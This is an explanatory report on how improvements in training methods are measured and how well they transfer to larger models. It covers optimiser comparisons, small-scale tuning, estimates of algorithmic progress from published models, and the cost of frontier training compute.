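An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch. Most developers of language models have used AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter based on its recent history. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's parameters as a table, or matrix. An adjustment to the matrix combines many independent patterns of change, and a few usually dominate. Muon makes the patterns about equally strong, so the weaker ones also affect the model. SOAP tracks how rows and columns vary together and uses this to choose better coordinates in which to apply AdamW's method.

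Papers introducing new optimisers typically claimed that these trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by comparing eleven optimisers, including AdamW. They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the text that Hoffmann's rule recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter). For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned the optimisers by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that helped, until none did. They measured each optimiser's speed by how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

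Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast just by raising the learning rate. Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either, because the best settings can differ between optimisers. Lion worked best when the parameters shrank towards zero about six times as strongly as they should under AdamW.

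After careful tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and SOAP were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size the extra speed no longer improved test scores, with the AdamW model averaging 67.2 percent across ten tests and the Muon model 67.0. Wen and colleagues used sixteen runs to fit scaling laws for AdamW and Muon, which predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the recommended amount of training text.

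Experimenters could also have picked the wrong optimiser by stopping runs early. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run, so the optimiser with the lowest loss halfway through might not have the lowest at the end.

Another benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently, with two improved versions of AdamW ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to hardware. Muon does better with larger batches. Semenov's group seems to have used one to eight graphics processors, on which small batches work well, and its most carefully tuned experiments used batches of no more than 100,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues had the equivalent of about twelve such processors and needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to keep them all busy. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*,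 argues more generally that a ranking cannot be separated from the test procedure that produced it.

### The same optimisers on much larger models

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP both reached lower losses than AdamW in tests at Nvidia, on models with up to 72 billion parameters and as much as 3 trillion tokens of text. The largest runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, some 35 times as much as the largest run by Wen and colleagues. If the trend that Wen and colleagues found had continued to that scale, developers of large models would have had no reason to leave AdamW.

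The results on tests of ability were mixed. On a 30-billion-parameter model with equal batches, Muon led AdamW by 2.9 points in mathematics and tied it in programming. On the 72-billion-parameter model, where Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's, Muon led by 4.5 points in programming but trailed by 3.3 in mathematics. Part of this could be chance, since AdamW's 4.6-point lead on the mathematics test with the larger gap amounts to 23 of 500 problems.

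At this size, Khona and colleagues used a rule that makes the typical adjustment equally large under each optimiser and otherwise gave the optimisers mostly the same settings, rather than tuning each one separately. This comparison is weak by the standards of Wen and colleagues. But the two sets of results may not conflict, because Wen and colleagues also found that the advantage of Muon and SOAP grows when a model of a given size trains on more text. Their unfavourable forecast for Muon assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 125 tokens for each of the 8 billion parameters it uses per token.

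Another experiment, on models with fewer than a billion parameters, suggests that the advantage does not disappear as models grow. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that Muon's loss was 0.057 below AdamW's at 124 million parameters, 0.042 below at 350 million and 0.041 below at 760 million. A constant gap in loss corresponds to more compute in a larger model, because the loss curve flattens and each further reduction takes more compute.

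Small experiments can also easily miss the benefit of an optimizer that works well with large batches. Larger batches let more chips share each step, which matters greatly to a company with thousands of chips but hardly at all to someone with one. AdamW did worse as Khona and colleagues increased the batch size, while Muon and SOAP trained stably on batches of up to 100 million tokens.

SOAP first needed a fix that a small test would not have suggested. To save time, the standard implementation updated SOAP's coordinates only every ten steps and left the current step's information out of the update. In a 621-million-parameter model, this made the loss unstable early in training, but the model recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training broke down and the result was much worse than with AdamW. The problem disappeared when Khona and colleagues updated the coordinates at every step with current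 information. Someone who tested the original implementation only at the larger size could reasonably have concluded that SOAP does not work on large models.

### How much tuning a small model needs

Both the Kaplan error and the inflated speed-ups arose partly because experimenters tuned their models badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad tuning is the main reason results from small models have seemed unreliable. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws cannot be trusted below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws' predictions on a model of 268 million.

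The researchers trained models with randomly chosen settings and kept the best results at each model size. They saw no scaling law with four settings per size, and no reliable one with 16. With 64, the law was visible but predicted larger models' results poorly. It was accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws for the loss, though a count that predicts loss well could still give a poor rule for dividing compute between model size and training text.

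The reason is that small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the random hyperparameter settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 percent chance of including at least one such setting for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. The small model will usually look worse than it should, so a line fitted from small to large models will be too steep. Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best result falls to about one as models grow.

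Models this small can be tuned thoroughly because they take little compute to train. If the training text increases in proportion to parameters, doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. One run with a billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 settings on the smallest model would take less than half a percent of the compute used by the billion-parameter run.

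Lourie and colleagues then applied their method to the change with the largest saving in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, rescaling the numbers inside a Transformer before each layer's calculation instead of after it. Researchers had needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on this change.

To compare the two designs, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 settings for the newer design at each size and about 512 for the older one at the two smaller sizes. Based on their compute figures, the whole experiment took about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model. The older design was harder to tune at every size and became only slightly easier to tune as the models grew. The newer design gave lower losses over the range they tested.

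Their fitted curves did not settle which design would win at very large sizes. The older design eventually came out ahead when the researchers let each design have its own floor, the loss it would approach with unlimited compute, but the newer one stayed ahead when they assumed a common floor. They preferred the newer design because the evidence near the measured points favoured it, and because a design that nobody can tune is a poor choice even if it is better in principle. This was sensible, but they already knew which design the field had adopted, so a fairer test would use the same procedure on a question that is still open.

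Such predictions generally estimate the floor poorly. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed closely near the data but gave very different floors. The 268-million-parameter test model was eight times larger than the largest model in the fit and used about 64 times the compute. The successful prediction at that distance is good evidence that small models can be useful, but a laboratory planning a frontier model has to predict much further.

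They also limit their claims to changes in the model, and choices about training text may carry over less well. In *Data Mixture Optimization*, Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) trained 472 models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of sources such as Wikipedia, books and computer code, and estimated that the best mixture changed with the size of the model. They also tried to predict how well a mixture would do at 1 billion parameters. For loss on scientific papers, a predictor that used half of their runs at that size explained 68 percent of the variation in the others. Adding the runs at 700 million parameters raised this to 92 percent, but adding all the smaller models as well raised it only to 93 percent. Each run lasted only 196 steps, so the best mixtures for fully trained models might behave differently.

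### Carrying settings to a larger model

Developers cannot try hundreds of settings on a full-size model, so they have to predict good ones from smaller models. Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the settings according to a network's width, the number of values in each layer. Each value is a sum over the values in the layer before, so a network sixteen times as wide has sixteen times as many terms in each sum. If training moves every term in the same direction by the same amount as before, the sum moves sixteen times as far, and training may become unstable. With the AdamW optimizer, the method therefore divides the learning rate for these layers by sixteen. It also changes the starting values of the parameters. A developer can then tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use the same basic rate for a wide one.

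Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a curve to them. Wen and colleagues did this for AdamW, then checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found. In their experiments, good settings therefore carried over to the larger model even though most of Muon's advantage did not. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many methods of carrying settings over work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings.

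Some settings still need their own rule for adjusting to model size. Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size on a 12-layer model and settled on about half a million tokens. According to the program's documentation on Mintlify, this was too small for a 26-layer model. The run that doubled it reached GPT-2's performance about 5 percent sooner than the previous run.

The best-known successful prediction is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had made the forecast from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Other researchers cannot check the forecast in detail because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training method. The small runs used the same method as GPT-4, so OpenAI was predicting how well one method would do with more compute. That is easier than predicting which of two methods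 will do better with more compute.

### Improvements that AI agents find on small models

In March 2026 Karpathy assigned an AI agent to improve nanochat. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes his program, autoresearch, as a simple loop in which the agent edits the training script, trains a model, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and found about 20 that lowered its loss.

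Karpathy then applied these changes to a 24-layer model. The time it took to match GPT-2 fell 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He later reported that a second round reduced it to 1.65 hours. In that round he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and it added new parts to the network as well as adjusting settings.

This is evidence of transfer, because the larger model was not the one the agent had been improving. However, the step from 12 layers to 24 is small, and both models belong to the same program. The 11 percent is also the combined effect of all 20 changes, so some of them may have done nothing for the larger model or made it slightly worse.

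Karpathy expects leading laboratories to use the same approach, with groups of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas on to larger and larger ones. He acknowledged that this is much more complex at scale (Fortune, 2026). His agent had to manage 630 lines of code, far fewer than in a leading laboratory's training program.

*No Second Run* describes an attempt to use agents on a full-size project, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model's developers doubted that cheap experiments could answer their hardest questions. A series of small models is informative if only the size changes, but in their project the network, software, training settings and text mixture all affected one another. A realistic experiment with all of these would have cost as much as the run itself.

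The developers therefore used two pilot runs, stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, to find faults rather than predict scores. In one pilot, two layers were sending far too much work to some parts of the network, although the average over all layers looked normal. Agents helped trace such problems through the software and training records. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Because they changed the text and the training settings at the same time, the developers could not say how much each repair contributed.

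### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Scaling laws usually predict loss, but developers want to know what a model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably as models grew. On other tasks, performance stayed near zero and then rose suddenly, fell as models grew, or fell and then recovered.

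Scores on a task can rise suddenly with model size even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose that solving a problem requires getting ten steps right. A small model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one problem in a thousand. A larger model with 80 percent accuracy per step will solve 11 percent, and a still larger one with 95 percent accuracy will solve 60 percent. Someone who tested only the two smaller models might not expect the third to solve most of the problems. Measuring accuracy per step would make the improvement easier to predict, but such measures help with only some tasks.

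Predicting an ability is harder than choosing the better of two methods. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same text to the same loss have about the same abilities. They checked this on several easy tests and found that both Transformer designs followed the same relation between loss and accuracy. If the relation holds, a researcher can choose the method that needs less compute to reach a given loss, without knowing what abilities come with that loss.

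The relation fails when the text changes. The models that Khona and colleagues trained may be another exception, since the one with the lower loss did worse in mathematics. The developers in *No Second Run* also found that the model with the best scores before later training was not always the best afterwards. They judged a partly trained model by giving it a little of the later training and measuring how much it improved.

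### Passing the wrong idea and rejecting the right one

A developer who tests ideas on small models can adopt one whose advantage fades at larger sizes, or reject one whose advantage would have grown. In an invented example, a laboratory tests two ideas with 10^18 FLOP. One cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, but its gain shrinks as compute to the power −0.05, close to the rate at which the advantage of matrix-based optimisers fell in experiments by Wen and colleagues. The other cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.05, but its gain grows as compute to the power 0.1.

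| Compute | Gain from the fading idea | Gain from the growing idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.40× | 1.05× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.11× | 1.66× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.88× | 2.64× |

If the laboratory ran only one small test, it would choose the fading idea, which makes training less efficient at 10^22 FLOP, and it might not even detect the other idea's effect. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* compares optimisers at 124 million parameters and reports losses with margins of error of about 0.009, larger than the 0.008 gap between Muon and SOAP.

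A second test at 10^20 FLOP would show the direction of both trends, but it would take a hundred times as much computing. Extrapolating from two points is also risky, as the later results for Muon suggest. Still, a laboratory that can afford such tests is more likely to choose the right idea, so cheaper computing can lead to better algorithms.

A developer who adopts an idea whose advantage shrinks as models grow will probably find out, because sooner or later someone compares it with the old method on a large model. It is harder to discover that a rejected idea would have worked on large models. Researchers know that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale because people went on to train large Transformers. If an idea fails its small test, usually nobody pays to try it on a large model. The number of good ideas lost this way is therefore unknown, and a laboratory could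 estimate it only by occasionally testing some of its rejected ideas on larger models.

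## Estimates from the record of published models

Experiments on small models can measure how much compute one change in method saves, but nobody can afford to retrain every important model of the past decade at full size. Researchers instead estimate the combined savings from the published record of models' test results, release dates and training compute. They can choose a test score and track the least compute used to reach it each year. They can also fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date, which lets them include models with very different scores.

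### Following one score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as their benchmark. Their copy of AlexNet included the right category among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy.

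| Network | Year | Compute needed, if AlexNet needs 100 | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 100 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 23 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 9 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 5 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 4 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 2.3 | 44× |

A 44-fold reduction in seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times better over the same period.

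The 44-fold gain depends on some details of the training. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Many of the newer networks first matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, when the standard recipe abruptly cut the learning rate. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the measured gain often rose by a factor of two to four.

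The choice of task matters even more. The same researchers found that in machine translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of almost four each year on average.

A fixed score also can't directly measure progress on things that no earlier model could do. Nobody knows how much compute a 2012 network would have needed to match the best networks of 2019, because nobody trained one on that scale. Hernandez and Brown therefore assumed that the savings in compute needed to match AlexNet's score also applied to the largest training runs. The compute used in those runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplied by the 25-fold gain from better methods, this gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 80 percent of that increase came from growth in the compute used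 for training.

### Fitting a formula

Three invented language models show how a formula can separate compute from methods.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2018 | 10^20 FLOP | 4.00 |
| B | 2018 | 10^21 FLOP | 3.56 |
| C | 2020 | 10^21 FLOP | 3.17 |

No two of these models have the same loss, so we can't directly measure how the compute needed to reach a given loss changed over time. A and B date from the same year, and the tenfold difference in compute lowered the loss by 11 percent. B and C used the same compute, and two years of better methods lowered the loss by the same percentage. Two years of progress were therefore equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or multiplying compute by about 3.2 each year.

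Without model B, the calculation would be impossible, because the improvement from A to C could be due entirely to compute, entirely to better methods, or to any mixture of the two. Real data come close to this situation because developers adopted new methods and increased compute at the same time.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fitted a formula of this kind to image networks and found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as compute. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the data covered a hundred models, and better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

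Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then applied the method to text. They collected more than 400 models and had enough information to use about 230, published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by the loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula, slightly simplified, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

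Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *Y* the date of publication and $Y_0$ a reference year. The first term is the error from having too small a network, and the second is the error from having too little text. Both terms can shrink over time even if *N* and *D* stay the same, and in this formula that decrease represents the effect of better methods.

The fit gave $\beta = 0.040$ and $b = 0.036$. Dividing $b$ by $\beta$ gives 0.9, so each year a token became worth $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5, of the previous year's tokens. For parameters, $\alpha$ was 0.068 and $a$ was 0.004, which gives a gain of only 1.06 times a year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the combined gain is about 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the compute needed halves roughly every nine months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues reported.

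The split between parameters and tokens is very uncertain. When the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher estimate for one usually came with a lower estimate for the other, so the total varied less than either part. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, so its estimate of progress in methods includes both.

Even the estimate of the total is very uncertain. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to a fall by a factor of about 3 a year, with an interval of about 1.5 to 64.

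As a check, Ho and colleagues also tracked the compute needed to reach three fixed scores. It halved about every 6 months for GPT-2's score, every 7 months for Gopher's, and every 15 months for that of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These figures are roughly consistent with the formula, but each comes from only a few models.

### The split between compute and methods

By this estimate, better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Ho and colleagues estimate that actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Effective compute therefore grew about 22-billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude. Compute accounts for 6 of these, or 58 percent, and better methods and data for the other 4.3.

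Other versions of this calculation give slightly different answers. Gundlach and colleagues apply the 22,000-fold figure to 2012–2023 and estimate that compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, which makes compute responsible for 7 of 11.3 orders, or 62 percent. The million-fold figure for compute is also a generous rounding. Ho and colleagues based it on compute doubling every six months, which gives about 260,000-fold growth over nine years and puts compute's share at 56 percent.

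The uncertainty in the halving time matters much more than these differences. If the halving time is 22 months, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of only 30 in nine years, and compute accounts for 80 percent of the growth. If it is 2 months, they cut it by a factor of about 10^16, which is not believable, and compute accounts for only 27 percent.

The figure of a 22,000-fold saving comes from compounding a yearly rate, and nobody has observed a saving that large. No comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues reproduced only part of the total. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the figure leaves out scale-dependent gains.

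Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. Starting from an old model, they calculated how much the predicted performance improved as they added each factor, such as more parameters or more efficient use of data. Because the result depends on the order of the factors, they averaged over all the orders. In the conference version of their paper, compute gets about 57 percent of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, and 76 percent for the improvement from that network to GPT-3. Compute's share is larger for GPT-3 because OpenAI used so much compute to train it.

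The growth in compute in these figures reflects higher spending as well as better chips. Moore's law accounts for only a small part of the 300,000-fold growth that Hernandez and Brown cite for 2012–2018. Most of the rest came from developers using more chips for longer, and from chips better suited to neural networks.

### When laboratories differ

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that a laboratory's methods may influence how much compute it uses.

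Suppose that model B in the invented example came from a laboratory that used extra compute to make up for poor methods, and got a loss of 3.80 instead of 3.56. Tenfold compute would then seem to lower the loss by only 5 percent. The formula would attribute the whole fall from 3.80 to 3.17 to better methods, and would estimate progress at nearly 60 times a year instead of 3.2. If the laboratory with the most compute also had the best methods, and got a loss of 3.40, the formula would overstate the effect of compute and estimate progress at only 1.6 times a year.

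The estimate is therefore too low if better-equipped laboratories also have better methods, and too high if laboratories with better methods use less compute. Whitfill thinks either is plausible. Firms with the largest data sets may also have the most skilled engineers, but a firm with better methods may not need a larger data set to beat its rivals. In a simulation with the data sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues used, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ.

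A comparison with experiments that keep the method fixed suggests that the published estimate is too high. In those experiments, the exponent for training text, $\beta$, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from the published models. The rate of progress is *b* divided by $\beta$, so if their estimate of $\beta$ is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too large. This rate appears in an exponent, so dividing it by nine would reduce a threefold saving each year to about 13 percent a year, and the total from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

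Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a ninefold correction is probably too large. The experiments used a formula with a floor and Ho and colleagues' main formula has none, so the exponents are not directly comparable, although Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor hardly changed theirs. The fixed-score estimates give a better reason for doubt because they do not use $\beta$ at all. At 13 percent a year, the compute needed to match a given model would halve about every six years, whereas the slowest of their three fixed-score estimates was 15 months. Those estimates could also be biased if the first models to reach a score used compute unusually inefficiently, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the gap.

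### Faster estimates for newer models

To study newer models, researchers need a measure of performance that stays useful when models start to get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get about 50 percent on that test.

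They assumed that a model's capability equals *k* times the natural logarithm of its training compute, plus a number for the quality of its methods and data. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe, so differences in compute explain most of the differences in their scores, which avoids much of Whitfill's problem.

The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, the part of the score that represents methods and data rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by about six each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

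The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. With *k* at 0.168, a developer who kept GPT-4's methods would need about 500 times its compute to match GPT-5. The multiple is about 190 with the Llama 2 family's *k* of 0.20, and about 6,300 with Llama 3.1's 0.12. The yearly saving ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold between the families, and from 1-fold to 50-fold with the statistical margins included. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

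The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year, and about 0.3 of that, or slightly more than half, would have come from better methods and data at constant compute. The uncertainty range for the 0.3 is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anything from about a fifth to nine tenths.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also measured progress at fixed scores. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and examined how quickly other developers can match a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the researcher fitted a line through the models that each reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

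| Score to reach | Models on the line | Dates | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |

The median over all the scores was 16 times a year. A weighted average, calculated on logarithms, gave 57, which the title rounds to 60. Removing the line for a score of 45 lowers the weighted average to about 25 but hardly changes the median, so 16 is the safer summary.

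Trend lines that cover only a few months can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, over a year.

A commenter on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that the high rates came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44× per year, but the median was still 16×. The commenter then withdrew the claim that these models explained most of the result.

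Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess, which he held loosely, was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, models would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Ho doubted that differences between their algorithms could explain this, and thought that better data and improvements whose benefits grow with compute probably accounted for much of it.

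| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text after initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress among the most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× |
| MIRI | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Ho's later guess | All training, including training after text prediction | 10× |

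The higher figures at the bottom of the table are therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and learn from the leading model's answers, which a developer at the frontier cannot do.

### What the record leaves out

Developers now continue training a model after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. They publish little about how much compute this post-training takes. An estimate that counts the better test scores but leaves out this compute will exaggerate how much compute better algorithms save, while one based only on text prediction will miss the benefit of post-training. That benefit can be large. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics questions as ordinary models with roughly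 ten times the training compute. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so training compute is no longer a full measure of the compute they need.

Distillation can appear to greatly reduce training compute in a single step. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because their compute figures leave out the training of the larger model they learned from. But developers do not always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data.

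Ho thinks the test preparation Millidge described exaggerates progress only slightly, since the models also improve at other tasks, but he could not say how large the exaggeration is. Estimates based on text prediction have a similar problem, because newer models can usually read a longer passage before predicting the next token, which makes prediction easier. Ho and colleagues roughly calculated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages was 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

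### Savings made while compute was growing

All these estimates come from years in which compute grew very quickly. They show that developers can now match an old result with far less compute, but not whether researchers would have found the better methods on the old budgets. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of these innovations would not have happened if the price of computing had not fallen, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. The commenter gives no measurements, but the published record cannot rule this out.

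The formulas attribute all improvement associated with a model's publication date to better methods, so it is easy to overlook that some gains, such as the Transformer's, depend on scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about those gains, a developer who still had a 2014 budget could not have obtained some of the 42 percent credited to methods and data since 2014.

Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or looking for cases in which a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods. Random assignment would give a more reliable estimate of how much compute known methods save. To learn whether people would have found those methods with less compute, researchers would have to vary the compute available during the search for them.

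## What computing costs the leading developers

Spending records show how much developers pay to look for better methods and to train the models they release, but they can't show what researchers would have discovered with fewer machines. Companies seldom publish these figures willingly. Most come from investor documents that journalists have seen, or from the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public.

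### The cost of one training run

A developer that rents its computers pays the number of chips times the hours it uses them times the hourly price per chip. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 63,000 chips would have run for 122 days, and the resulting 185 million chip-hours would have cost about $390 million at $2.12 each. The run would have cost $130 million if all three figures were at the low end of their ranges, and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end.

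The rent covers chips, buildings and electricity together. To separate the costs, Epoch AI studied the development of four earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. It included the supporting experiments as well as the final run, and charged each model only for the part of the hardware's useful life that it used up. (Pricing training runs at cloud rental rates instead gives figures about twice as high on average.)

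Chips, other server parts and networking made up 47 to 67 percent of the total cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. If the hardware had been half the price, these models would have cost a quarter to a third less. Free electricity would have saved 6 percent at most. A lack of electricity can still hold up a project, because a company can't use chips it has no power for.

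The newest of those four models dates from 2023. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 appeared in March of that year, or about twofold a year. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, training cost $4.1 billion in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI took these figures from press reports.

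### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Before a final run, developers also use computing to test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the training compute of its models:

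$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose training a model takes 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation, training takes 1.12 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. At 15 percent, it costs $3.7 million. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

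| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2 percent. That figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments that led to Hailuo.

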